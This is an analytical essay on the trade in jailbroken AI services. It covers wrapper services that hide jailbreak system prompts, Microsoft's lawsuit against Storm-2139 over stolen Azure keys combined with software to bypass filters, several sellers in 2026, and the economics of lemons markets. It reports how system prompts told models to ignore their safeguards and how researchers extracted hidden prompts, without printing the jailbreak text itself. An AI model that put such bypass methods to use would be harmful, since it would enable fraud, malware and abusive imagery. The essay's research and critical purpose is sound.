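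To see how much the services added to what was freely available, the researchers compared malicious code from five of them with code they obtained by using public jailbreaks on GPT-3.5. They scored each pair from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). On average, a service's code was slightly more similar to the public jailbreaks' code (0.20 to 0.26) than to the other services' code (0.17 to 0.19). One pair of programs was identical apart from the comments. This suggests that customers could often have got similar code free, but it does not prove that the sellers had copied public prompts, because two different jailbreaks on the same model can produce the same program.

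The secrecy is also easy to break. The researchers extracted the instructions from 54 of the 55 free projects that hid them. Sellers with money at stake may take more care, but they must still include the jailbreak in the model's input, so the model can be made to repeat it. A wrapper service therefore seems to hide its jailbreak mainly from customers who don't try to extract it.

### How a service closes

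By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked. The three that ran on the Davinci models, which were among the most capable in the study, had stopped because OpenAI withdrew those models. OpenAI had announced in *GPT-4 API general availability*, a notice to all its customers, that it would withdraw both models on 4 January 2024 as part of a routine retirement of older products. It was not acting against the sellers, and may not have known that they existed.

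OpenAI could also have closed them on purpose. A wrapper service hides its prompt from customers but sends it to the provider with every request. A provider that recognises the prompt can revoke the seller's API key, which cuts off every customer at once. In this respect, a wrapper service is more fragile than a freely shared prompt, whose users the provider would have to find and ban one by one.

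The seller can open another account or switch to another provider. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a service whose seller claimed to have an independent model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. The developer had advertised it as running on its own servers without other companies' APIs, according to the security company TrendAI. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to the service, SecurityBrief Asia reports. But Google's model, Gemini, was only one of several that the service used, so losing one supplier may not be enough to put such a seller out of business.

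### An old brand on new models

The seller who took in over $28,000 owned the best-known brand of the 14. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, tells its history. Simonovich works for the security company Cato Networks. The developer of the original product started from GPT-J, a small open-weight model released in 2021, and began selling access in June 2023. A subscription generally cost between €60 and €100 a month, and a private installation cost around €5,000. On 8 August the journalist Brian Krebs published the name of the man behind it, and the service closed the same day. Its authors blamed the publicity. (The payments that Lin and colleagues traced continued into September.)

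After the product ended, other sellers began to use its name for their own chatbots. Simonovich gained access to two of these, which different sellers had advertised on the same forum in October 2024 and February 2025. Customers used both through a chatbot on a messaging app, where one seller's channel had about 7,500 members. Both wrote a phishing email and a script for stealing Windows passwords when asked.

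Neither seller appeared to have built a model from scratch. In its replies to Simonovich, the newer product described itself as running on Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and revealed a system prompt with instructions to ignore Grok's safeguards. A few days later, the seller had added instructions not to reveal the prompt, but Simonovich extracted those as well.

The older product's hidden system prompt told it not to answer like "the standard Mixtral model", which is an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The chatbot also gave technical details about itself that matched Mixtral's design. Chatbots are often wrong about what they are, so the wording of the system prompt is better evidence than anything either product said about itself. Simonovich was highly confident that the product was built on Mixtral. He thought the seller had probably trained it further on criminal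 material, but showed no direct evidence of that training.

Products under this name are usually assembled from open-source models and other tools, according to CyberScoop's *Uncensored AI tool traced to Mistral xAI Grok*. The one that ran on Grok shows that a seller can take over an established brand with little more than an API key and a page of instructions. Prices have fallen since 2023. Techzine reports that a later version cost $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life. The lifetime price equals about 15 months at the annual rate, so the seller may not have expected the product or its customers to last much longer.

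### Hosted models and downloaded weights

xAI and Mistral AI are in very different positions. In The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, Simonovich said that xAI could in theory look for the sellers' system prompts and revoke their API keys, though he expected a game of cat and mouse. Neither company answered The Record's requests for comment, so it is unclear whether xAI did this.

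Other providers act on the misuse they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it used what it learned from each one to strengthen its safeguards. A provider that finds a wrapper service can do the same, and patching one seller's jailbreak may also stop others who use the same prompt.

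Mistral AI can't do any of this to a copy of Mixtral on someone else's computer. There is no key to revoke, and the company doesn't see the requests. It can train its next model to refuse more often, but existing copies of Mixtral will keep working as before. Simonovich did not establish where the seller was running Mixtral. If the seller was renting it from a hosting company, that company could cut off the service, but the seller could run the same model elsewhere.

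No AI company can shut down a service that runs on an open-weight model, but others can act against the business around it. A messaging app can delete the seller's channel, a payment company can close the account, and a journalist can publish the owner's name. Krebs's article apparently ended the original service, which ran on such a model. The seller of a downloaded model also has to pay for computers powerful enough to run it, and does not get the improvements that a provider makes to a hosted one. Using a downloaded model was a real handicap in 2023. Luna, the only downloadable model among the nine services in the table, produced readable emails but no fake web page that opened.

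## Stolen access sold with a bypass: Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

A seller can use a commercial model without paying the provider by using somebody else's API key. Microsoft accused a group of doing this in a lawsuit filed in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. It alleges that the group, which it calls Storm-2139, stole keys from Microsoft's customers, added software to get around the safeguards, and let other people use the result. These people then made thousands of harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities.

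Most of the detail comes from Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), which gives only one side's allegations. The stolen keys belonged to customers of Azure OpenAI, a service through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's text and image models. The complaint describes misuse of the image generator DALL-E.

Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that somebody was using customers' keys to make prohibited content. It dates the activity from 26 July to at least 17 September, and believes it would have continued if the company had not cancelled and replaced the keys. The group therefore had stolen access for at least seven weeks, although individual keys may have stopped working sooner. Another passage extends the alleged fraud to "at least January 2025", but that date is less reliable because it has a leftover placeholder instead of a day.

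When the case became public in January 2025, Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the group had exploited customer credentials collected from public websites. Seven weeks later, Microsoft told the court that it did not know precisely how the defendants had obtained all the keys. Programmers sometimes leave keys in published code by mistake, but keys also leak in data breaches, and Microsoft had evidence that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in breached data.

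### Who did what

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides Storm-2139 into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who modified and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price; and users, who made the images.

On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and Vietnam, but it described their roles inconsistently. It publicly called them the "primary developers" of the tools, while its chart of the group shows only the Hong Kong defendant as a creator and the other three as providers. In the complaint, all four are "infrastructure providers". The Iranian defendant allegedly controlled the image tool's website and source code as well as stolen keys, so at least one person seems to have been both a creator and a provider.

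Microsoft had also traced one person to Illinois and another to Florida. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but kept the right to bring them again. An unnamed provider appeared to live in Austria.

The complaint lists seven unnamed users. Four allegedly made intimate images of celebrities without their consent. The other three, who appeared to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, got into Microsoft's systems but did not appear to have made anything that broke its rules. They may just have wanted to use a paid service at someone else's expense.

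Users also helped get past the safeguards. Microsoft alleges that the four who made celebrity images contributed "prompt engineering", meaning they wrote and refined requests. Providers allegedly gave customers detailed instructions for producing harmful content. Storm-2139's customers therefore got access, software and advice but, unlike customers of a wrapper service, still had to find wording that worked.

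### What was for sale

According to the complaint, anybody who visited the image tool's website could get its code. The group had apparently given away the software that helped with the bypass, so working keys were the scarce part. Giving the software away fits Arrow's account of why information is hard to sell. Keys differ from information because each request uses up part of a balance that somebody has paid for.

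Microsoft alleges that one or more of the providers sold access, but the amended complaint contains no prices or revenue figures. In January, Masada said that seizing the group's website would help Microsoft find out how the services made money.

The only price comes from an anonymous message to Microsoft's lawyers. It pointed them to a chat server, allegedly run by the British defendant, that offered Azure access for over $100, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme*. The article does not specify how much access this bought or for how long. Microsoft published a screenshot of what appears to be the same message, which mentions a service with more than 3,500 users.

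The sender also wrote that "the old guys you are trying to sue don't even sell anything", and that the people on the chat server were the real business. Microsoft suspected that several of its correspondents belonged to Storm-2139 and were trying to shift the blame, so the price and the number of users are unreliable. But the claim that the first defendants sold nothing is plausible, since people had shared jailbreaks free for two years by then. Some of the group may have been running a free service with stolen keys before others began to charge for it.

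### Who bore the cost

The customers whose keys were stolen were the first to lose money. Microsoft alleges that the defendants knew they were draining these customers' balances and did it partly to avoid paying for the service themselves. Several of the victims were US companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

Microsoft did not give a total for its customers' losses or tell the court whether it had refunded them. It claimed to have lost at least $5,000 itself in a year and said its investigation had cost well over that. The $5,000 is the minimum loss that the computer-fraud law requires, so it doesn't show how much Microsoft lost.

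When someone abuses a stolen key, suspicion also falls on the key's owner. Once Microsoft's staff confirm abuse on an account, the company emails the customer, and severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension. The owner therefore gets the warning and could lose the service over images they never asked for. The person who made the images loses only that key and can carry on with another, which gives a seller an advantage over running a jailbreak on their own account.

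The people shown in the images were harmed too. Microsoft withheld their names and kept the images and prompts out of its filings to avoid spreading them further.

### The seizure and the reaction to it

Microsoft's original complaint stayed under seal until 10 January 2025. By then a judge had authorised the company to seize a website it considered essential to the operation, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft could redirect the site's traffic to its own servers and study it. The company also obtained faster access to evidence and an order to preserve it at places that hosted parts of the group's infrastructure, a spokesperson said in CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme*.

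Microsoft did not have to find the defendants for the seizure to go ahead. When it sued, it knew the ten of them only by the websites, keys and tools they used. It argued that the Virginia court had authority partly because the group's web addresses ended in .org and .net, and the organisations that manage those endings are based in Reston, Virginia. Some of the images had also passed through a computer in the state. An American court could therefore act against the website of a person who appeared to live in Iran.

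The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which lasts while a case continues. Neither order is a final ruling that the defendants broke the law.

Soon after the court unsealed the papers on 10 January, members of the group were guessing who the unnamed defendants were in chat channels that Microsoft was watching. One mocked another for leaking his own first name online. Some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. On 11 January, one of the lawyers received an email telling him to look for the man Microsoft later named as its British defendant.

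Microsoft presents this infighting as proof that legal action disrupts such groups and deters their members. The reaction shows that members were alarmed, and some handed over useful leads. It is harder to judge whether the legal action deterred anyone. Microsoft had replaced the stolen keys four months earlier, and if the tip about the chat server was accurate, someone was still selling access in January.

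### The legal claims

Microsoft brought seven claims, five under federal statutes and two under Virginia law. The Hong Kong defendant faces only two of the seven. He allegedly built a version of the software for Google's cloud service and included what appeared to be stolen Google keys. Microsoft does not directly accuse him of entering its own systems.

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Made against the Hong Kong defendant? |
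|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entering Microsoft's computers without permission and causing a loss | No |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, circumvention | Getting past the controls on access to Microsoft's copyrighted software | No |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, trafficking | Supplying tools designed mainly for that purpose | Yes |
| Lanham Act (trademarks) | Making or distributing images with embedded data that named Microsoft as their source | No |
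| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act | Running an enterprise through repeated wire fraud and misuse of access credentials | Yes |
| Trespass to chattels (Virginia) | Interfering with Microsoft's computers | No |
| Tortious interference (Virginia) | Interfering with customers' contracts by draining their accounts | No |

Under each of its two copyright claims, Microsoft can ask for between $200 and $2,500 per violation without having to prove its losses. It alleges at least 2,500 violations under each claim, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim. Under the racketeering claim, it can ask for three times its actual damages. Collecting any of this from defendants in Iran or Vietnam could be difficult.

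Microsoft did not sue for breach of contract, even though its customer agreement forbids customers to "work around any technical limitations" or to rent out the service. This is probably because the accounts belonged to the victims, and using them did not make the defendants parties to the agreement.

Microsoft did bring a contract claim in a 2026 case about software certificates, which computers use to decide whether to trust a program. According to internetcases' *Computer Crime* (2026), two of the defendants allegedly set up more than 580 fraudulent Microsoft accounts, used them to obtain certificates and sold the certificates to criminals. The case did not involve AI models, but a seller who opens accounts under false pretences to resell access to a chatbot could face the same claim.

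### Whether the law reaches a bare prompt

Most of Microsoft's claims against Storm-2139 would be weak against someone who sells only the text of a jailbreak. The customer pastes the prompt into their own account, so nobody has stolen a key or used up a stranger's balance. Microsoft's computer-fraud claim, for example, relies on the requirement that users prove they are licensed customers before they can enter the system, and the buyer of a prompt normally is one.

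The buyer would probably be breaking the provider's terms, and the provider could close the account or sue. The seller's liability is less obvious. Anyone who develops jailbreaks for a commercial chatbot has to test them, and has probably accepted the same terms to do so. But the breach would then be the testing, which costs the provider very little. A provider might also argue that the seller was encouraging customers to break their contracts. Microsoft's interference claim concerns thieves who emptied customers' accounts, so it offers only limited support for that argument.

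The trafficking claim comes closest to covering the sale of a prompt, because it applies to people who supply a means of circumvention, whether or not they use it. Microsoft argues that its content filters are copyrighted creative works, and that the defendants got around them to reach parts of its software that would otherwise have been closed to them. If a court accepted this, a provider could argue that a prompt written to beat a filter is also an illegal circumvention tool.

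There are good reasons to doubt that the argument would extend that far. A paying customer already has permission to send requests to the software, including its filters. A filter mostly limits what the software produces, whereas the statute protects measures that control access to a copyrighted work. A court would also have to decide that a few paragraphs of ordinary language count as the kind of "technology" the statute covers.

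The court can decide Microsoft's case without answering any of these questions, because the defendants allegedly supplied software for use with stolen keys. The case therefore leaves open whether selling a bare prompt is legal, even in the Eastern District of Virginia, where Microsoft filed it. Other laws may apply to what a customer does with the prompt. For instance, a seller who knowingly helped somebody commit fraud could be liable for that help, regardless of how the law classifies the prompt.

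### What has happened since

In February 2025 Microsoft was preparing to refer members of the group to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. In July 2026 Microsoft's list of its cases, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, still mentioned no arrest or judgment against them. It described only the seizure of the group's domains and called the operation "FizzDogg".

The omission is weak evidence that nobody had been arrested, because Microsoft reports such results in other cases. The same list includes arrests in Nigeria in December 2025 linked to one phishing service. It also includes a case from February 2026, when an Egyptian court sentenced the sellers of another phishing service to two to three years in prison. Both groups sold kits for stealing passwords, not access to a jailbroken model. The Egyptian sentences came about 15 months after the sellers' domains were seized.

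The civil case may not produce a ruling on the harder questions either. Defendants abroad can ignore an American lawsuit. In an earlier case in New York, three alleged sellers of fake Microsoft accounts never appeared, and Microsoft applied to win by default, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction*. If the Storm-2139 defendants do the same, Microsoft could win without anyone contesting its theory that a content filter is a copyrighted work with a lock on it.

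## Sellers in 2026 and what their customers received

In Microsoft's account of Storm-2139, working keys were the scarce part of the package. By the spring of 2026, a newcomer to a Russian-language crime forum was telling readers where to buy a key to Anthropic's Claude for $4. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes what the newcomer did next. Maor works for Cato Networks, whose earlier research traced an old criminal brand to Grok and Mixtral.

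### From a free tutorial to a product

The newcomer started by giving away a tutorial on jailbreaking Claude Opus. Maor dates the post to 13 March, but Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, dates it to 31 March. The later date fits better with Maor's remark that the product came "nearly three months later", on 21 June.

The seller said he was new to the forum and wanted to earn trust by being useful. He wasn't selling anything yet. Giving his methods away was a sensible way to deal with Arrow's information paradox, because readers could test them, and one confirmed them in a detailed reply. He could no longer charge for those methods, but he gained a reputation he could use to sell something else.

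He also claimed that one of his techniques worked "in 90% of cases". He did not say how many times he had tried it, on what requests, or what he counted as success, so the figure is best treated as advertising. The rest of the tutorial suggests he was less confident, because he recommended alternatives in case Claude still refused. These were other models, including open-weight ones, and, as a last resort, a server rented at $3 an hour to run an uncensored copy of the open-weight model GLM-5.

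The June product scans websites for security flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 works on the most serious ones, GLM-5 writes the reports on how to exploit them, and 14 existing scanning tools do the more routine work. According to the advertisement, a customer enters a web address and gets a report in under ten minutes. The jailbreak is now one component of a larger program, and the customer doesn't have to write a prompt.

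The seller offered free access to the first 50 testers and was looking for partners to help him make money, so Maor exaggerates in calling this a commercially deployed platform. Maor gives no price or number of customers, and does not report testing the product.

The seller also advertised that his instructions to Opus came from a leaked system prompt for Fable 5, a model released on 9 June and suspended within days. Maor thinks the leak is enormously important because the system prompt is the main source of the model's absolute prohibitions. That is doubtful, since refusal training and the classifiers work separately from the system prompt, and Anthropic publishes its system prompts anyway. But the connection to the most talked-about model of the month probably made the advertisement more effective.

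### Bare prompts in messaging channels

There is less evidence that people were selling prompts on their own. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* covers the days around Fable 5's release. One forum user asked whether anyone had tried a jailbreak on the new models and mentioned that cheap jailbreak prompts were for sale through messaging channels and bots. ZeroFox, which monitors such forums for clients, relays this remark but gives no prices.

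ZeroFox did see some offers directly. On 8 June, one person claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including the latest versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. This offer listed no price either, and ZeroFox did not report testing any of the prompts.

ZeroFox found no offers of a Fable 5 jailbreak on the messaging app, but it did find a free one on a forum. A day after the model's release, a user there claimed to have bypassed its restrictions on hacking topics and posted the complete jailbreak file, with a demonstration and an explanation. The post gained its author some attention whether or not the file worked, and if it did work, it was already too late for anyone to charge for the same thing.

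### Jailbroken Grok at five prices

A third seller ran an ordinary website that appeared in Google search results. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* describes the service, which promised answers to everything and took payment in cryptocurrency. ThreatDown, the business division of the security company Malwarebytes, published the research on 19 August 2026.

| Monthly price | Messages included | Price per message |
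|---|---|---|
| Free | Limited | – |
| $12.99 | About 200 | 6.5 cents |
| $34.99 | About 600 | 5.8 cents |
| $59.99 | About 1,200 | 5.0 cents |
| $99 | About 1,800 | 5.5 cents |

Customers could also pay 10 cents a message without subscribing. The $99 plan cost more per message than the plan below it, apparently because it added four assistants that specialised in tasks such as hiding money and inventing identities. Background reports on people cost between 55 and 90 cents each.

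The seller had advertised the service on a crime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", but the code that the website sent to every visitor's browser listed the companies whose models the service used, with links to the pages where the owner topped up the accounts. Grok handled all the ordinary conversations. When ThreatDown asked the chatbot for its instructions, it produced a system prompt telling the model to ignore its limits. It also identified itself as Grok 4, although the code listed versions of Grok 3. Both are xAI models, and the code is better evidence of which version the service used.

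The website claimed 2,300 active users and more than 18,400 messages, or about eight per user. At 10 cents each, those messages would have brought in $1,840. Actual revenue could be higher, since subscribers pay whether or not they use their allowance, or lower, since some users were on the free plan. By these numbers, which the owner had reason to exaggerate, the business was small and its typical user soon stopped.

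ThreatDown argues that such a service is hard to close because each of its suppliers sees only part of it. For example, the payment company sees a transfer but not what it bought, and the company carrying the traffic doesn't know what it is for. This is less true of xAI, which received the ordinary conversations with the jailbreak attached. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Grok's terms prohibit both jailbreaking and reselling its answers, but no one had said publicly whether the accounts had been cut off.

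Grok may also have appealed to the reseller because it is cheap to break, which matters when every patch means finding a new jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports a test of four leading models in which Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, and Grok's weakest area cost only $24. The service also offered Claude, at 15 cents a message, but ThreatDown could not tell where that access came from and does not report whether the jailbreak worked on Claude.

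### What one service's source code contained

The best evidence on what customers received comes from one service's leaked source code. Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and ITMO University in St Petersburg examined the code for a study published in December 2026. *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (Открытые системы, 2026) summarises their findings. The service had more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 of whom had paid.

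The seller advertised an AI without restrictions that could scan computers for openings and write viruses that kept changing their own code to avoid detection. The researchers found that neither function existed. Paying customers received an ordinary open-weight model from Mistral AI, with a system prompt instructing it to pretend to be an AI without restrictions. It answered questions with the help of publicly available articles about cybersecurity.

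CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) identifies the model as Mistral-7B, a small one, and reports that the service was sold under the same old brand name as the two Simonovich examined. Those two did comply with his requests.

At most about 5% of registered users paid (200 out of 4,000 or more). The rest may have included people who tried the chatbot and were disappointed, people who only wanted to look, and some researchers and journalists.

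The reports don't give the service's own price. Similar services in the study sold for between $60 and $700. If this one charged a price in that range and each of its 200 customers paid once, it earned between $12,000 and $140,000. This assumes the leaked records were complete and the seller gave no discounts. If customers instead paid every month and stayed for three months on average, both figures would triple.

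Oleg Skulkin of BI.ZONE, another Russian security company, gave CNews lower prices for ordinary subscriptions, at $20 to $50 a month. At those prices, 200 simultaneous subscribers would have brought in $4,000 to $10,000 a month. Either way, the seller could have made a living, since the model was free and small enough to be cheap to run. Counting all registered users as customers would have overestimated the revenue about twentyfold.

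Skulkin puts premium subscriptions at $200 to $350 a month and the most expensive at $1,000. A high price doesn't guarantee an original product. TrendAI reports that the service whose accounts Google disabled had charged $300 a month for what its developer called custom-built models. Google disabled the accounts after finding that the service relied on jailbroken commercial models.

### What a purchase delivers

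The leaked service seems to have been worse than some of its competitors. In *The Blueprint for Malicious AI* (2026), researchers at the security company SOCRadar bought access to another service using the old brand. They talked to a bot and then to a person who spoke little English, paid in cryptocurrency, and got access within about an hour.

The chatbot did not refuse any of the requests SOCRadar describes. It wrote a program that recorded what someone types, but the researchers noted that similar scripts were easy to find online. It produced a working imitation of Google's sign-in page. Its attempt at ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, hardly worked, though SOCRadar thought it might serve as a starting point. SOCRadar called the experience "mediocre at best". A handful of requests to one service can't show how common good results are, but they do show that a buyer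 could get some help with simple tasks.

Customers also had to trust the seller with their personal details. SOCRadar reports that in February 2026 a forum user posted what he said was the customer database of another website that used the brand, with the email addresses and payment records of more than 19,000 people. That number can't be compared with the 4,000 in the Positive Technologies study, because there is no evidence that the two leaks concern the same service.

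### Why bad services survive

Arrow explained why a buyer has trouble judging a piece of information. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains what happens to an entire market when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His main example was the market for used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car.

In a small numerical model from Akerlof, restated here in dollars, cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car should sell. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars sell for the same price, *p*, and only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth *p*/2 to its owner and 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, to a buyer. If the price is $1,000, the buyer gets a car worth $750 on average. Lowering the price doesn't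 help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then drop out. Buyers who understand this won't buy at any price, and the market disappears.

Someone with an excellent jailbreak can use it himself or report it for a bounty, and he may prefer either to selling it at a price lowered by all the useless ones. Someone with a useless jailbreak has no better option than to sell it. The trade should therefore attract poor jailbreaks and, by Akerlof's argument about used cars, eventually collapse.

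The market hasn't collapsed, partly because many buyers don't know how bad the average service is. Skulkin describes the main customers as beginners who pay to avoid getting past a model's restrictions or running a model themselves. Beginners are also poor judges of what they receive, since someone who could tell whether a piece of malware would work might not need a chatbot to write it. At $12.99, a curious buyer loses little if the service is bad. Sellers' costs are also low, so a service can survive on customers who pay once and never return.

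Akerlof listed guarantees and brand names among the things that keep such markets going. Customers can punish a brand's owner for bad quality by not buying again, but this doesn't work when any stranger can adopt the name. SOCRadar reported that another seller was advertising a replacement for $10 the day after the original service under the best-known brand closed in 2023.

In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio applied Akerlof's argument to crime. People in open chat channels were selling stolen card numbers for a small fraction of the money supposedly in the accounts. Herley and Florêncio argued that this was because many sellers were "rippers", who took the payment and delivered nothing. The risk of meeting one acted as a tax on every honest deal. Criminals who had found partners they trusted had good reason to avoid the open channels,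 which left newcomers and the people who preyed on them.

The same suspicion is reasonable when someone offers unlimited malware for the price of a streaming subscription. But the offer could still be genuine, because the owner of a wrapper service can rent the same jailbreak to thousands of customers at once, whereas only so many people can empty a stolen account.

Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes several people who said the same seller cheated them when they tried to buy access to a criminal chatbot. Talos, the research arm of the networking company Cisco, thinks such fraud is one reason many criminals use jailbreaks on ordinary models instead. If so, fraudulent sellers are driving customers to the free prompts that their services were supposed to replace.

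Forums try to control fraud. Sophos' *Laughter in the dark* examines how criminals scam each other and how their forums police it. SOCRadar found threads denouncing some of the chatbots as cash grabs, but such warnings only help people who read the forum. A customer who finds a service through a search engine sees the seller's own website. Cryptocurrency payments are also hard to recover.

### The older trade in exploits

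An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, such as a web browser. A "zero-day" exploit uses a flaw that the program's maker doesn't know about, so no patch exists. Exploit sellers face Arrow's paradox and patches, as jailbreak sellers do.

Exploit prices can be far higher. In 2019 Zerodium, a company that bought exploits and resold them to governments, advertised up to $2.5 million for the rarest kind, which could take over an Android phone without its owner clicking on anything. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007), the security researcher Charlie Miller describes selling a Linux exploit to a US government buyer for $50,000 and losing another sale when Microsoft patched the flaw during the negotiations.

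Serious buyers of exploits can protect themselves by testing an exploit before paying in full or by spreading the payment over time. Vlad Tsyrklevich's *Hacking Team* (2015), which draws on the leaked emails of an Italian spyware company, describes a $45,000 Adobe Flash exploit paid for in three monthly instalments. Instalments give the buyer some protection against an early patch. They also discourage the seller from offering the exploit to too many others, since each use makes discovery more likely.

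Criminal markets have developed protections for buyers too, so bad goods are not inevitable in them. *Then and Now* (2016), by Luca Allodi, Marco Corradin and Fabio Massacci, compares a failed forum for stolen cards with a busy Russian one for exploits and other attack tools. Cheats had overrun the card forum. On the Russian forum, moderators enforced the rules, so traders' reputations were a useful guide. The researchers compared its design to that of legitimate online markets such as eBay.

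None of the three sellers described at the start of this section appears to have offered instalments or a refund. The scanner's free trial and the Grok reseller's free plan came closest to a guarantee, but they only let customers see a sample and didn't protect them from a patch the following week. Stronger protection would hardly be worth arranging for such small sums.

When a software company fixes a flaw, millions of people may take months to install the update, and an old exploit still works on their computers until they do. But a chatbot runs on the provider's own servers, so a patch can reach every customer at once. Software exploits can also last for years before there is a patch. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 zero-days for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and put the average life of an exploit at 6.9 years.

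There is a limit to what anyone will pay for even a good jailbreak, because a patient customer could often get the same text or code from another model. An exploit, by contrast, may be the only way into a particular phone.

### Uncensored models as a rival product

Some sellers market their services to buyers who fear that a jailbreak will be patched. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes a service that Sophos found in August 2026, advertised as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Sophos thinks such a service is more stable than one that depends on a jailbreak, because no outside provider can patch its model.

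The forum advertisement listed subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month. The seller's website listed them under different names at $22, $34.75 and $47.14. Sophos noted the difference without explaining it. The website was about 37% cheaper at every level, so the difference looks more like a deliberate discount than a mistake. The forum advertisement also offered a private model trained on the customer's own data, at a price to be agreed.

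The seller claimed to have built his own model with 120 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Sophos couldn't verify this, and suspected with low confidence that the service used Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. When researchers asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, it supplied the code with an explanation in Russian. The researchers didn't run the code, so the test doesn't show whether it worked.

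Other companies also report that hardly anyone in this trade builds their own model. AhnLab's *Spread and Evolution of AI-Based Hacking Tools* describes the commercial tools as either wrappers around other companies' models or uncensored models from Hugging Face. ReliaQuest found that forum users now talk less about custom criminal chatbots and more about choosing between leading commercial models and uncensored open-weight ones.

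Paid uncensored models compete with free ones. SiliconANGLE reports that in July 2026 ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face labeled as uncensored or something similar, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* used a broader search and found 12,360 repositories. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026*, forum users want to run such models themselves to avoid moderation and account bans and to keep their activities private. Subscribers to a paid model give up some of that privacy because the seller can read what they type.

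Computing power is all the seller has left to charge for. A server powerful enough for a large uncensored model would cost $2,160 to run continuously for 30 days, at the $3 an hour quoted in the Claude tutorial. Few beginners would pay that, but 50 customers paying $47.14 each would cover it. Someone who needs only a small model can run it on a good home computer and has little reason to subscribe.

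### Counting advertisements

The largest figure quoted for this market comes from the Russian company RED Security, which analysed more than 700,000 advertisements from underground forums between October 2025 and October 2026, according to *Дипфейки и джейлбрейк* (Третьяк, 2026). Jailbreak prompts accounted for 22% of the advertisements, second to deepfakes (fake video and voices) at 25%. The most popular target was the Chinese model DeepSeek, which sellers considered relatively easy and cheap to break.

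If the percentages apply to all 700,000 advertisements, about 154,000 of them were for jailbreak prompts in a year. The article does not make clear whether they do, and the company may have searched 700,000 advertisements of every kind and calculated the shares only among those that involved AI.

RED Security's figure is hard to reconcile with earlier research unless it was counted very differently. Lin and colleagues found only 25 advertisements for malicious chatbots in about a year. They didn't count bare prompts, and the market has grown since, but sellers also repost the same advertisement many times on many forums, so RED Security's figure could include many repeats.

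Третьяк writes that demand for AI tools for attacks and fraud rose about fivefold in a year. According to CNews' *На теневых форумах за год в пять раз выросло число предложений ИИ-инструментов* (2026), it was the number of advertisements that rose. Advertising can rise without a rise in demand. In a lemons market, sellers who cheat their customers need a steady supply of new ones and may advertise more than sellers whose customers come back. Herley and Florêncio similarly criticized attempts to measure the underground economy by adding up what people in chat channels offered for sale.

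Perhaps more usefully, CNews' *Каждое третье объявление об ИИ на теневых форумах предлагает готовый сервис* (2026) reports the company's observation that supply moved in 2026 from loose prompts and instructions towards ready-made services. These services made up one in three of the AI advertisements. The seller of the website scanner made the same move in about three months.

### What security companies gain

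Almost all the evidence on sellers in 2026 comes from companies that sell protection against them. These companies have access to closed forums and staff to monitor them, and little would be known about the trade without their reports. But they choose which sellers to write about, and frightening ones attract more customers for their products. ThreatDown's article ends by warning readers that they have six months to prepare and inviting them to download a report. SOCRadar's ends by promoting its own AI agents.

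This interest affects the conclusions more than the details. ThreatDown took its list of suppliers from code that any visitor to the website could have checked, and the list supports the modest claim that the service was Grok with a jailbreak. The article's suggestion that collective safety depends on keeping such abilities too expensive for criminals is much less well supported, because ThreatDown didn't show that the customers had done any harm with them. ZeroFox writes that jailbreak offers pose "significant security concerns", but it had no evidence that anyone had bought one.

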